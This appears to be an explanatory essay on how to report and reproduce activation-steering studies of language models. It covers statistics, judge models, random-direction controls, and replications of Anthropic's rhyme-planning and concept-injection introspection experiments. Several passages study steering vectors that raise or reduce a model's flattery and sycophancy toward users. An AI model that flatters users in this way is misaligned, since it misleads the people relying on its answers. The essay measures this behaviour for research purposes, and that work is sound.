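For an effect seen in 10 of 50 trials, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 11 to 33 per cent, so a second team that finds 14 per cent has not contradicted the first. The second team's rate is uncertain too, so even 5 in 50, just below the interval, would be weak evidence of a real difference (Fisher's exact test gives *p* ≈ 0.26). Two matching rates from 50 trials each would also confirm the size of the effect only roughly.

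The usual formula for a confidence interval fails when the count is zero, as it often is without steering. For 0 in 50, it gives an interval of zero width, as if the model could never show the behaviour. The Wilson interval for the same count runs up to about 7 per cent. NeurIPS asks authors how they calculated their error bars, and in small samples the method can change the conclusion, but anyone can recalculate the interval if the paper prints the raw counts.

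### The unsteered baseline and the damage

The flattery study's 61 per cent is hard to interpret without the model's unsteered rate of 12 per cent. If the second team's model already flatters in 40 per cent of answers without steering, a rise to 61 per cent is a much smaller effect. The baseline should also be measured with the same software and settings as the steered result. *From Behavior to Mechanism* ran the whole steering pipeline at strength zero, which would also reveal any difference between that software and the system that produced the original answers.

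Strong steering can ruin the text as well as change it, and a judge that looks only for flattery may accept a string of repeated compliments. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, a benchmark for steering methods, had a judge give each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the target concept (*C*), for following the instruction (*I*) and for fluency (*F*). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

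3 / (1/*C* + 1/*I* + 1/*F*)

If any of the three scores is zero, the combined score is zero, so gibberish full of compliments gets no credit. But an answer with two full marks and a 1 scores 1.5 whether it barely mentions the concept, half ignores the question or reads badly. Papers that report a combined score should therefore report its parts too. Papers that use the same formula can still reach different conclusions. Wu and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders steered worse than simple baselines, while *Steering LLMs?* (2026) used the same formula and concluded that they can do better.

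Other researchers test for damage separately. In *Where to Steer* (2026), GPT-5.5 rated fluency, repetition and coherence from 1 to 5, and every average stayed above 4.5. Raj required his interventions to preserve accuracy on three standard tests of knowledge and common sense. The interventions he accepted with a tolerance of 3 percentage points still raised perplexity on ordinary text by about 7 per cent and lowered accuracy on school mathematics by 10 points on average. With only 64 mathematics problems, the drop was statistically clear in just 14 of 56 cases. A paper reporting that steering "preserved capabilities" must therefore list the capabilities tested.

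### Choosing settings and reporting them on the same data

A team can choose the layer and strength on one set of questions and report results on another. This helps avoid reporting a setting that scored best only by chance, as in the earlier example of 160 settings. Wu and colleagues split the ten instructions for each concept in half for this purpose.

Raj used one set of questions to choose the layer and strength of 109 interventions, and fixed both before looking at the final test questions. The probability of the target answer shifted by an average of 12.5 percentage points on the first set and 12.4 on the test questions, so the first figure was barely inflated. He had 68 to 300 questions per behaviour for choosing the settings, and a team with only five might well see a larger drop.

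The damage results replicated much less often than the effects on behaviour. Under the strictest limit, a loss of at most 1 percentage point, Raj chose 24 interventions that appeared safe. On new data, 23 of them still changed the behaviour, but only 9 still passed the damage tests. He notes that a test this strict can fail a harmless intervention by chance, so the other 15 were not necessarily harmful. Authors who hold back fresh questions to confirm the effect should also hold some back to retest for damage.

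### The judge's version, prompt and mistakes

A paper that uses a judge model should report the exact version, not just a name such as "Mistral-Small", and the full prompt rather than a summary, because both can change the result. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had successive versions of three open models grade the same research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93 per cent of 300 proposals the same score, although its written comments were specific to each one. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning partly restored the spread of scores, but hardly changed the older version's scores. These findings may not carry over to steered answers, which are a different task from proposals, and the same Mistral version graded computer code without this problem.

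Authors should also say what their software does when it can't read the judge's verdict. Suppose the judge labels 183 of the 300 steered answers flattering and returns something unreadable for 30. Counting those 30 as not flattering gives 61 per cent, and dropping them gives 68. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) report this problem in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, from an experiment in which pairs of judges debated which of two answers was better. Their program recorded "A" whenever it couldn't read a first verdict and didn't save the raw replies, so they couldn't tell how many verdicts were real without rerunning the experiment. Hand-written rules need the same care, as the miscounted rhymes in the next section show.

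A check against human raters can show whether the judge is good enough. In Luo and colleagues' study, three people graded 1,368 answers, and the judge's average F1 score against their grades was 0.56, below the 0.80 the team had required in advance. The team therefore based its main conclusions about free text on the human grades. The check should cover steered and unsteered answers separately. A judge that overrates both equally will distort the two rates but may leave the difference between them roughly right, whereas one that scores steered text as flattery because of its odd style will produce a false effect.

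### When the judge is retired

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, steered open models towards truthful answers and published their code. In one of the models, Alpaca, the share of truthful answers rose from 32.5 to 65.1 per cent. They graded the answers with judges that earlier researchers had made by training OpenAI's GPT-3 on the task. By February 2024, eight months after the paper, OpenAI had withdrawn the underlying model, according to the page for an open replacement, *truthfulqa truth judge llama2 7B*. Nobody could then repeat the original grading, although anyone could still run the steering code.

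The judge model can also change while it is still available. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) points out that some commercial model names are aliases, which the vendor can redirect to another version. Fixing the version may not be enough on a service that passes requests to several providers, because they may run the same model at different precision (*A Judge Should Know What Changed*, 2026). Authors should therefore record the provider and the dates of grading as well as the version. *JudgeArena* (2026), which presents software that logs every setting of a judge, acknowledges that no log can make a hosted model repeatable if its behaviour changes.

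The best protection against the judge being retired is to publish every answer, with the exact request sent to the judge and its reply, so that others can regrade the answers. If regrading with a new judge still gives a gap like the one between 12 and 61 per cent in the flattery study, the finding doesn't depend on the retired judge, even if both rates change. If the gap disappears, readers can compare the old and new verdicts and read the answers on which the judges disagreed.

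Zhang and Yang suggest testing a replacement judge with about 200 calls on a sample of items before trusting it. If the new judge ranks the items as before but is stricter or more lenient, the team can correct the old scores. If the ranking has changed, the team has to grade everything again. If nearly all items get the same score, the team should not use the new judge. A newer judge is not necessarily worse at grading old material. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025), judges trained on stronger models' answers graded weaker models' answers about as well as judges trained on those weaker answers.

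### Would any push have done the same?

Even a well-measured effect may have little to do with the concept the vector is named after, because any large disturbance might make a model more or less agreeable. The standard check is a random-direction control, which adds random vectors of the same length. Luo and colleagues instead compared directions that disturbed the model equally overall, using their measure of divergence on neutral prompts.

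They applied this to a vector meant to reduce sycophancy in Qwen3-14B, using 128 questions with two possible answers each. The vector raised the log-odds of the wanted answer by 4.23 on average, which multiplies the odds by about 69. They then tested 960 other directions. Some were entirely random, and others were random mixtures of the eight directions along which the activations varied most. They made the rest by rebuilding the vector from the original pairs of examples, randomly choosing for each pair which answer counted as the wanted one.

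| Direction | Effect exceeded by the top 5 per cent | Number that beat the real vector |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 |
| Random mixture of the eight main directions | 3.84 | 0 of 320 |
| Original pairs with random signs | 4.12 | 4 of 320 |

Random directions raised the log-odds by 1.12 on average, or 26.5 per cent of the real vector's effect, so about a quarter of the effect required no information about sycophancy. The rest depended on the direction, but not all of that is evidence for the label. Directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.3 to the real vector, or about 73 degrees away from it, achieved 73 per cent of its effect, and those with a similarity of 0.5 achieved 85 per cent. Direction did matter, since reversing the vector changed the log-odds by −3.90. But many other directions would have reduced sycophancy nearly as well, so the result does not identify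 this one as the model's representation of sycophancy.

The control with random signs partly compared the vector with near-copies of itself. If all the pairs differed in exactly the same way, flipping some of them would only shorten or reverse the vector, and adjusting the strength would restore its full effect. The real pairs' differences were similar enough that a quarter of the rebuilt vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the original, and the four that beat the original were all above 0.8. Luo and colleagues recommend publishing these similarities, which takes almost no computation.

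The vector failed the team's test because four of the 320 random directions did at least as well. The *p*-value for such a comparison is one plus the number of random directions that do at least as well as the vector, divided by one plus the number tried. Here that is 5/321 ≈ 0.016, above the threshold of 0.01 that the team had set in advance. A paper should therefore report how many random directions it tried, because with only 20, the *p*-value can't fall below 1/21, or about 0.048, however good the vector is.

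The vector also failed a stricter requirement on its weakest effects because it moved at least seven of the 128 questions the wrong way by 1.5 or more. Luo and colleagues don't know how sensitive that part of the test is, but vectors for switching from English to French passed every part in two models. The 26.5 per cent figure comes from one behaviour at one layer of one model, so it can't be used to decide how much to deduct elsewhere.

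Across Raj's 109 interventions, random directions had almost no effect on average, even when they disturbed the model as much as the real vectors did, while the real vectors shifted the target probability by 12 percentage points. Part of this contrast may come from how he averaged. He steered both towards and against each behaviour and counted movement in the intended direction as positive. If any disturbance made a model less sycophantic, the random directions' effect would count as a success when he steered against sycophancy and as a failure when he steered towards it, and the two would largely cancel. Authors should report random controls separately for each direction of steering.

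### Untrained models and the dead salmon

Another control is to repeat the whole analysis on a network with random weights, as Méloux and colleagues (2025) recommend in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. This is the equivalent of a 2009 test in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because the method made many comparisons without correcting for chance.

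They tried it on BERT, an older language model. For each layer, they trained a simple classifier to tell from the activations whether a film review was positive or negative. Every layer did better than guessing, which many papers would report as evidence that BERT represents sentiment. But when they repeated the procedure on 100 copies with random weights, no layer of the trained model was statistically distinguishable from the copies. Even a random network gives different words different activations, so a classifier can learn which words appear in positive reviews. In a similar test on parts of speech, the trained model's middle layers were distinguishable from the copies, so the control doesn't reject everything.

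An untrained copy of the model is a useful control when authors argue that their vector represents flattery because the activations for flattering and candid prompts separate cleanly. If the activations separate just as well in the untrained copy, the difference may come from the words of the prompts. Feature dictionaries need this control too, since other researchers have found features that looked meaningful in random transformers. The control doesn't work for steered text, because an untrained model writes gibberish. Méloux and colleagues add that some alternatives to an untrained model, such as shuffling the labels, require no retraining and little computation, so a model's size doesn't justify omitting them.

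### What code would show, and what it would not

Public code would answer many of these questions without any effort from the authors, but it would leave others open.

| Detail | What public code normally shows | What authors must still write down |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome and scoring | The formula, and the treatment of unreadable verdicts | Why this outcome supports the claim |
| Test questions | The questions, if the files are included | Where they came from, and which ones the authors dropped |
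| Sampling | Temperature, length limit, samples per question | Any answers they removed by hand |
| Judge | The prompt and the model name requested | Provider, dates, and agreement with human raters |
| Layer and strength | The final values | How many settings they tried, and on which data |
| Baseline and damage | The tests in the final scripts | Any other tests they ran, with the results |
| Controls | How the script makes random directions | How they matched the disturbance, and any controls that failed |

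A team must report what is in the right-hand column whether or not its code is public. If it withholds the code, it must also write out what is in the middle column, most of which fits in a page or two plus the prompts.

Unlike the other items, a control has to be run, not just described. If the model is open, others can add a missing control later. For example, the 2026 reproducibility challenge at BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, invited researchers to retest published results against random and trivial baselines. If the model is private, only the company can run the control, so it has to do so before it publishes.

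## What happened when others rebuilt Anthropic's rhyme-planning experiment?

Several teams have used steering to change the rhymes that open models write. In most of these models, steering did not work at the line break, where Anthropic had applied it, and the most detailed attempt found no sign of a plan there. The models, the methods or a setting that Anthropic did not report could each explain the difference. The follow-ups have narrowed the possibilities, but outsiders cannot determine which explanation is right without Anthropic's model.

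### A rhyme chosen before the line

A language model writes one token at a time. It could pick a rhyming word only when it reaches the end of the line, or it could plan, choosing the word in advance and writing towards it. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found evidence of planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from Anthropic. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

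Lindsey and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, a feature dictionary whose features read the residual stream at one layer and can write to all later layers. They traced the output "rabbit" back to the features that contributed to it. Some of the important features represented "rabbit" and "habit" and were active on the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

They then suppressed these two features and injected one for "green", which they had found in another poem. This changed the predicted last word only when they did it at the line break. Suppressing "rabbit" also changed the words leading up to the rhyme, so that the line fitted "habit". In a wider test, they injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70 per cent of cases.

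Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and they describe their case studies as existence proofs from a biased sample.

### What the original leaves out

Anthropic kept the model and its 30-million-feature dictionary private, but published the prompt, an interactive diagram of the features involved and some sample lines. Outsiders therefore had to replicate the experiment on another model, which required the original settings.

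The text on poems gives neither the steering strength nor the layer at which the intervention stops, though the method requires choosing both. Lindsey and colleagues explain that they suppress features by setting them to a negative multiple of their original value, but not which multiple they used for the poems. The missing strength looks more like an oversight than a company secret, because they report strengths for another experiment in the same paper. To make the model give synonyms instead of antonyms, they injected features at six times their usual activation, and the output began to change at about four times.

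Baseline probabilities are also missing. This hardly matters for the 25 poems, because a line that should rhyme with "light" or "fall" will almost never end in "green" without steering. It matters more for the test of different positions, where readers need to know how likely the new word was without steering.

The 70 per cent figure is also ambiguous. Since 70 per cent of 25 is 17.5, it probably means 35 of 50 trials, with each poem used once for each word. The Wilson interval would then be about 56 to 81 per cent, even if two trials on the same poem are treated as independent. One of the examples listed as a success for "rabbit" ends with "a timid hare", so either the team counted near-synonyms or the example is in the wrong list. A second team that accepted only the exact word could get a lower rate from identical outputs.

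### Steering rhymes in open models

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) is the closest follow-up to the original. It is not entirely independent, because Ameisen works at Anthropic and co-wrote the original, and Hanna did the research on an Anthropic fellowship. But they released their code and used open models, five versions of Qwen3 with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Their dictionaries were ordinary transcoders, one for each layer.

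They count a model as planning only if it holds a representation of a future word that both causes it to write that word (forward planning) and shapes the words in between so that they lead up to it (backward planning). To test this on couplets, they looked for features at the end of the first line that represented its rhyming sound. They multiplied these by −3 and added the features for a different rhyme at 7 times their original activation. They found both numbers "via manual search".

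In the two largest models, about 40 per cent of the steered lines ended in the new rhyme, a good result given that the largest model rhymed correctly only about 60 per cent of the time without steering. Backward planning was mostly absent. Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from both the steered and the original lines and had the steered model complete them. It produced the new rhyme about equally often in both cases, so the earlier words in the steered line had not made that rhyme more likely. The larger models usually seemed to retrieve the rhyme sound from the end of the first line only when they were near the end of the second.

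Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, used ordinary steering vectors instead of a dictionary. They considered the original experiment impossible to reproduce independently, partly because the model was private and partly because cross-layer transcoders are so expensive to train. They built each vector from 85 lines for each of two rhymes, multiplied it by 1.5 and added it at a single token. Across 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, steering at the last word of the first line reliably changed the rhyme, and in most models the new rhyme appeared about as often as the correct one had before steering.

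Maar and colleagues also found backward planning in every model. They removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word without steering. It chose a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance would predict, so the rest of the line must have made that rhyme more likely. This seems to contradict Hanna and Ameisen, but they kept steering towards the new rhyme while the model filled in the last word, which could hide a modest contribution from the words before it.

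The two studies agree that information about the rhyme is available at the end of the first line, but they don't show that the line break itself matters in most models. In Maar and colleagues' tests, steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, reached a similar result by activation patching, in which researchers replace a model's activations at one token with its activations from a different text. They tested Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models at more than ten sizes. Patching the line break changed the rhyme in 63 per cent of cases in Gemma 3 27B. For every other model, the upper end of their confidence interval was 21 per cent or less. Patching the last word of the line worked broadly across all three families in models with about 3 billion parameters or more.

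This contradicts the original less than it may appear to. Lindsey and colleagues varied the steering position only for features that represent whole words, such as "rabbit" and "green". Their diagram also shows features for the rhyming sound on the last word of the first line, which feed the word features on the line break. Steering those sound features on that last word might well have worked in Claude too.

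### Three claims on four small models

*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) came closest to repeating the test of different positions, with cross-layer transcoders and a suppress-and-inject intervention like Anthropic's. Jacopin wrote it for the reproducibility track of the BlackboxNLP workshop, and he divided the original result into three claims and tested each one. He combined four open models, with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, and six open dictionaries into seven main set-ups, which he ran on a single consumer graphics card.

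| Claim | Jacopin's result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Steering works at only one position | One effective position in all seven set-ups | Generalises, though the position is partly generic |
| That position is the line break | It was the last token of the prompt in six set-ups and the token before it in the seventh | Not recovered |
| Features for the planned word are active on the line break | Rhyme features were about as common there as in the middle of a line, or rarer | Not recovered |

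Most of his prompts were four-line poems that stopped just before the final rhyme, such as one whose third line ends in "about" and whose fourth begins "And found a hidden passage". In Gemma 2 2B, he suppressed features for words like "about" and "out" and injected one for "around". This raised the probability of "around" from about 1 in 20 million to 48 per cent when done at the last token, but had no effect at any line break. Llama 3.2 1B showed the same pattern, with a peak of 85 per cent. In the other five set-ups, all on Qwen3 models, the injected word never reached 1 per cent, so the effect was measurable but would hardly ever change the text.

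The first claim also held in a larger set of 444 combinations of prompt and injected feature. In all 247 that had a detectable effect, the effect peaked at the last token. But the effects of random features tended to peak there too, because the model predicts the next word directly from that token. A peak at one position therefore doesn't show that the model selects the word there. The size of the effect is more informative. In Gemma and Llama, the chosen feature produced probabilities hundreds to more than a hundred thousand times higher than any random feature did for its own favoured word.

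For the third claim, Jacopin checked every active feature in one prompt per set-up and counted those that pointed to the coming rhyme. He writes that their share was never higher at the line breaks than mid-line, but his table shows it slightly higher in three of the seven set-ups, at most 0.76 per cent compared with 0.69. That difference is too small to suggest a plan.

The prompts left out only the last word, so the model had nothing to plan. Jacopin therefore also cut the poems off at the line break before the fourth line, steered there, and let the model write the whole line. An early version of this test used one prompt and 20 lines per condition, too few to distinguish a near-zero effect from any other effect below 40 per cent. After a reviewer asked for a power calculation, he reran the test with 8,640 lines.

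In the larger run, steering at the line break strongly affected the next token but did not change the rhyme. In Gemma with the smaller of its two dictionaries, "around" became the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 cases. A typical result, "Around the beach he soon found out", opens with the injected word and still rhymes with "about".

### When a repeated word counts as a rhyme

Before the run, Jacopin decided to count a line as redirected if its last word belonged to the injected rhyme group. By that measure, steering Gemma raised the number of redirected lines from 21 to 38 out of 720 (*p* = 0.03). This apparent, weak evidence of planning depended on lines that merely repeated the injected word, "around", at the end, which counted because the word belongs to its own rhyme group. Without those lines, the increase was from 17 to 23, which chance could easily produce (*p* = 0.42).

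He then tried stricter measures. Under the strictest, which excluded every line containing "around" anywhere, the number of lines ending in the rhyme group fell from 17 without steering to zero with it. He concludes that steering removes redirected rhymes that the model would have produced by itself. That conclusion is too strong, because "around" appeared in 703 of the 720 steered lines, leaving only 17 to examine. Of the 715 unsteered lines that lacked "around", 17, or 2.4 per cent, ended in the rhyme group. At that rate, a sample of 17 lines would contain none about two times in three.

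The fairest reading is that steering at the line break made no clear difference to the rhyme. Jacopin reports the counts for all six measures and labels the recount as exploratory, so readers can disagree with his interpretation of it. Any steering study in which the injected word could satisfy the success measure needs the same check.

### How much the settings mattered

Because the original paper gave no steering strength, Jacopin tried eight values from 0.5 to 100. The best value was 25 for both Gemma and Llama, the two set-ups where steering could change the text. It was 5 for one Qwen3 set-up and 1 for another, but in the latter the injected word's probability never exceeded about 5 in a million, so no strength worked in practice. The range of best values therefore probably overstates how much the missing number matters.

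The choice of feature made a larger difference. In one set-up with Qwen3-0.6B, Jacopin injected the top feature for a whole rhyme group, which raised the probability of the word "myself" to 3.5 times its baseline. With everything else unchanged, injecting the feature that most resembled "myself" raised it to 33,860 times its baseline. In other set-ups the broad feature did better by a factor of three, so a second team has no simple rule for choosing between them. If a paper injects one hand-picked feature and doesn't identify it or describe how it was chosen, another team may get a very different result.

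Even the larger of these two effects raised the probability to only 0.9 per cent, because the baseline was less than 1 in 3 million. Random features in the same set-up came within a factor of four of this result for their own favoured words. Jacopin therefore recommends reporting the baseline, the probability after steering and some measure of what the model writes.

How much suppressing the old rhyme mattered also varied between set-ups. When Jacopin only injected the new feature, one Qwen3 set-up kept 96 per cent of its effect, while another kept about a fourteenth. His suppression also worked differently from Anthropic's. His features for the old rhyme were inactive at the last token in all seven set-ups, so setting them to a negative value added a push away from those words rather than removing anything.

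Jacopin also tried Maar and colleagues' simpler method on three of their models, and found that the steering vectors had very different lengths: 4.0 in Llama 3.2 1B, 11.5 in Llama 3.2 3B and 116.1 in Gemma 2 2B. Multiplying by their fixed factor of 1.5 gives lengths of about 6, 17 and 174. Jacopin argues that this distorts comparisons between models. He may be right, but we can't tell from his figures because he doesn't report the lengths of the residual streams.

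Jacopin's report of reproducing Maar and colleagues' main result needs similar caution. In Llama 3.2 3B, steering lowered the rhyme rate from 60 to 30 per cent. Six lines changed, all from rhyming to not rhyming, which implies that he tested only 20 lines. This shows only that the model lost the old rhyme, whereas Maar and colleagues had shown that models produce the new one. They had also searched for the best layer, but Jacopin always steered about 80 per cent of the way through the model.

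### The errors in Jacopin's own code

Jacopin (2026) had already tested the claim about positions in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, published in April. The first version presented the result as a replication of Anthropic's. The curve had the same shape, flat with a single sharp peak, and Jacopin called the position of the peak "the planning site". But Anthropic's peak was at the line break, and his was at the last token of the prompt. A correction in July 2026 limits the claimed replication to the existence of a single effective position.

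The same correction withdraws a set of measurements made with the wrong input. A transcoder should receive the residual stream from before the step it imitates, but Jacopin's code had supplied the stream from after that step. Three rhyme features in Gemma had therefore appeared active at the last token, with values of 0.98, 0.25 and 0.36, but all three are exactly zero with the correct input. The steering results didn't depend on this part of the code, so checking them could not reveal the mistake. Jacopin found it by testing whether the transcoder could reconstruct the model's output. The reconstruction was good with the correct input and worse than useless with the wrong one.

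He lists several smaller problems. The code made a wrong assumption about the start token, so on Qwen3 it measured the probability of "self" instead of "myself". Software changes moved one headline probability from 0.777 to 0.687, although the model's weights were identical. Some old files recorded a baseline that was wrong by a factor of about 50. A control that should have had no effect exposed a fault in the patching code. In a comparison of two types of transcoder, the cross-layer type seemed to fail, but correcting the rule for ranking features produced a probability gain of about 0.9.

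These mistakes show how easily errors happen in this kind of work, though they don't suggest that Anthropic made similar ones. Jacopin has published his code, data and feature identifiers, so others can look for any remaining mistakes, but nobody outside Anthropic can check the original experiment in the same way.

### Why the results differ

Jacopin had to change several things at once. He used much smaller models, and dictionaries with at most 2.5 million features instead of 30 million. He also had no suitable tool for tracing features back from a finished line, as Lindsey and colleagues had done, so he compared each feature's direction with the model's vocabulary and kept the features that favoured clear English words. This method tends to find features that make the model say a word immediately, and could miss features that represent a word the model will need later.

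Jacopin's strongest evidence against this explanation comes from a test that needs no features. He took pairs of poems that were identical up to the last word of the third line, which set a different rhyme in each poem. He copied the entire residual stream at the line break, in every layer, from one poem into the other and let the model write the fourth line. That line took the rhyme of the poem the activations came from in 11 of 1,260 cases, compared with 4 without patching (*p* = 0.12). The activations at the line break differed between the two poems, with cosine similarities as low as 0.925, but the difference had little or no effect on the rhyme.

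Another team had reached a similar conclusion with a method closer to Anthropic's. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) gave the carrot line to the instruct version of Gemma 2 2B, which continued with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." The team traced the features behind that rhyme and found no evidence of planning, so the way of finding features probably doesn't explain the negative result for this model. The patching test worked only on Gemma because Llama 3.2 1B rhymed too rarely on the poems the test required. The explanation remains open for Llama and Qwen3.

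The unstated strength is also unlikely to be the explanation by itself, since Jacopin tried values across a 200-fold range and patching doesn't involve a strength. But his comparison of the two protocols omits another difference. Lindsey and colleagues fixed the altered activations up to a chosen layer and let the later layers respond freely, while Jacopin added his directions at every layer from the feature's own to the last. He describes this as the same design, and the difference may matter little, but nobody can repeat the original version exactly without the layer number, which wasn't reported.

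The remaining difference is in the models themselves. Jacopin describes his as two to three orders of magnitude smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku, which can only be an estimate because Anthropic has not published Haiku's size. Size probably matters, since Hanna and Ameisen found that planning increased with it. But training or architecture must also matter, because steering at the line break worked in Gemma 2 9B and had no pronounced effect in the larger Qwen3 32B.

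Outsiders can test Anthropic's approach on open models, and several have, but they can't try Jacopin's approach on Claude. If his way of finding features also failed at Claude's line breaks, the method would explain at least part of the mismatch. If it succeeded there, the mismatch would have to come from the models or their dictionaries. Anthropic could run both this test and the patching test while releasing only the results.

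### Why "not recovered" and not "refuted"

Jacopin writes that he did "not recover" the second and third claims, and he says explicitly that he does not apply "refute" to anything in the paper. An earlier version concluded that the small models improvise, but reviewers objected that failing to find a plan does not establish this. He now treats improvisation as the simplest explanation of his results rather than as a finding.

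The cautious wording is right for the original claim, which concerns Claude 3.5 Haiku. No result from Gemma or Llama could show that Claude does not plan its rhymes, especially as Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of their poems. The wording is arguably too cautious for the narrower question of whether Jacopin's intervention at the line break redirects rhymes in the models he tested. In the runs where the models wrote whole lines, he could have detected redirection rates of 1.3 to 6.1 per cent, depending on the set-up, and he saw no clear effect. Those runs rule out an effect anywhere near 70 per cent in that setting.

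He says he reproduced the shape of Anthropic's curve but not its mechanism. He next wants to find the smallest model in which the entire result replicates, including the features at the line break. Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B are the obvious starting points, because steering at the line break already works in both and anyone can download them.

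## What happened when others rebuilt Anthropic's concept-injection experiment?

Researchers outside Anthropic have got several open models to report that someone had tampered with their activations, mostly by following Anthropic's published description. They disagree about whether the models can identify the injected concept or only guess, and about whether to call the result introspection. The description was much fuller than the one for the rhyme experiment, so these replications are a better test of how far a careful written description can replace code.

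### Asking Claude about an injected thought

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tests whether a model's statements about its internal state depend on that state. Conversation alone can't show this, because models have learned from human writing how to sound introspective. Lindsey therefore built a steering vector for a concept such as "bread", added it to Claude's residual stream, and asked Claude whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about.

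A trial counted as a success only if Claude wrote coherently, named the right concept, and reported an injected thought no later than its first mention of that concept. The order matters because injecting a concept such as bread makes a model talk about bread anyway, and a model that has already done so could work out from its own words that something was wrong.

At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected concept in about 20 per cent of trials, and it never claimed to detect one in 100 trials without an injection. With 50 trials per setting, the uncertainty range is about 11 to 33 per cent, and Lindsey picked the best of many settings, which could inflate the rate. But a variant of the prompt gave a similar rate of 18 per cent, so luck probably doesn't explain much of the result. This variant let Claude talk about any concept if it detected nothing, so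 it didn't need to claim a detection to mention the injected concept.

### What a second team gets from the text

Lindsey prints the full prompt, which tells the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" and will do so in half of the trials. He also explains how the team computed the vectors. They prompted the model with "Tell me about" and a word, recorded the activations on the last token before the answer, and subtracted the average activations for 100 other words. An appendix lists those 100 words and the 50 concepts. The team steered the model from the blank line before the question to the end of the answer.

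The appendix also covers most of the measurement. The team tried strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8, and found 2 and 4 about equally good. It sampled up to 100 tokens per answer at temperature 1, and Claude Sonnet 4 graded the answers with prompts that Lindsey prints. The paper still has small inconsistencies, such as an extraction prompt that has a full stop in the main text but not in the web version's appendix. The full stop probably makes no difference, but only someone with the code could check which version the team ran.

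Outsiders don't have the model, the code or the vectors, and the paper includes only sample answers. It gives the best layer only as "about two thirds" of the way through the model and doesn't report how many layers the team tried.

### Strength 2 of what?

The paper also doesn't give the unit of strength, even in the appendix, so a strength of 2 could mean twice the raw vector or twice a rescaled one.

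The closest thing to a clue is a test with random vectors. Claude reported these only when they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, and then in 9 of 100 trials. This shows that a higher strength means a longer injected vector, which is true whether or not the concept vector is rescaled first. Since the recipe doesn't mention rescaling, the natural assumption is that it uses the raw vector.

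A rebuild that assumes a different injection strength can produce a misleading null result. In *Same size, different mind*, the blogger bamdad tested Qwen2.5 models with up to 32 billion parameters and first set the strength relative to the residual stream, at a level that had produced coherent text in another steering study. No model named the concept in any of its 216 trials. The steering had hardly changed the model's next-token probabilities, with a KL divergence of 0.012 compared with 0.009 for a random direction, so the result was weak evidence that the models were too small, even though the controls looked healthy. By bamdad's estimate, the push was 4 to 18 times weaker than Lindsey's would have been with raw vectors.

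With the concept vector injected at twice its raw length, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B reported and named the concept in 5 of 216 trials and in none of the control trials. The added strength may not fully explain these successes, because bamdad also replaced the judge after an outage had caused the old one to record some answers as failures. Five successes across six concepts is also a small number. But the divergence, which was measured without a judge, shows that the first injection was too weak to test the claim.

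### Rebuilds on open models

The first detailed rebuild changed much of the original procedure. In *Small Models Can Introspect, Too* (2025), the researcher vgel steered Qwen2.5-Coder-32B at 22 layers, with a strength of 20 and vectors built by a different method. The steering covered only the opening message and the model's first reply, and stopped before the question, so the model could detect the injection only through the keys and values it had stored for the earlier tokens.

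When vgel injected "cat" and asked the model whether anything had happened, it said no, but the probability that its next word would be "yes" rose from 0.150 to 0.522 per cent. After vgel added an explanation of how language models might introspect, along with the abstract of Lindsey's paper, the same injection raised the probability from 0.757 to 53 per cent. With filler text of the same length in place of the explanation, the probability reached only 4 per cent. Leaving this explanation out of a paper would make the result almost impossible to reproduce.

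The post became a paper, *Latent Introspection* (2026), which reports that an informative prompt raised sensitivity to injections from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent while raising false alarms by only 0.6 percentage points. In *Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)*, the team reports that vague, incorrect and even poetic explanations produced similar shifts.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, stayed closer to the original experiment. They used Lindsey's prompt and steered the same tokens, testing his 50 concepts and 771 others on two very large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They multiplied the raw concept vector by the injection strength. Both models reported injections at every layer tested. Neither reported an injection in the trials without one, but there were only 30 of these trials for Qwen and 50 for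 Llama.

Their code and their strengths for Qwen both build on an earlier replication by Parikh (2025), with the strengths taken directly from it. This saves work and makes results easier to compare. But wherever Lindsey's text is ambiguous, Parikh's reading could become the default, and agreement between teams that share the code would not show that the reading was right.

Lederman and Mahowald also report higher rates than Lindsey's method would give, because they exclude incoherent answers from the total. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 60 are garbled and 8 of the rest name the concept. Lindsey would report a rate of 8 per cent, and Lederman and Mahowald 20 per cent. The difference could be large at high injection strengths, because they required only 5 per cent of answers to be coherent. For Llama, they also dropped strengths at which the best detection rate was below 25 per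 cent, which makes the reported rates look better.

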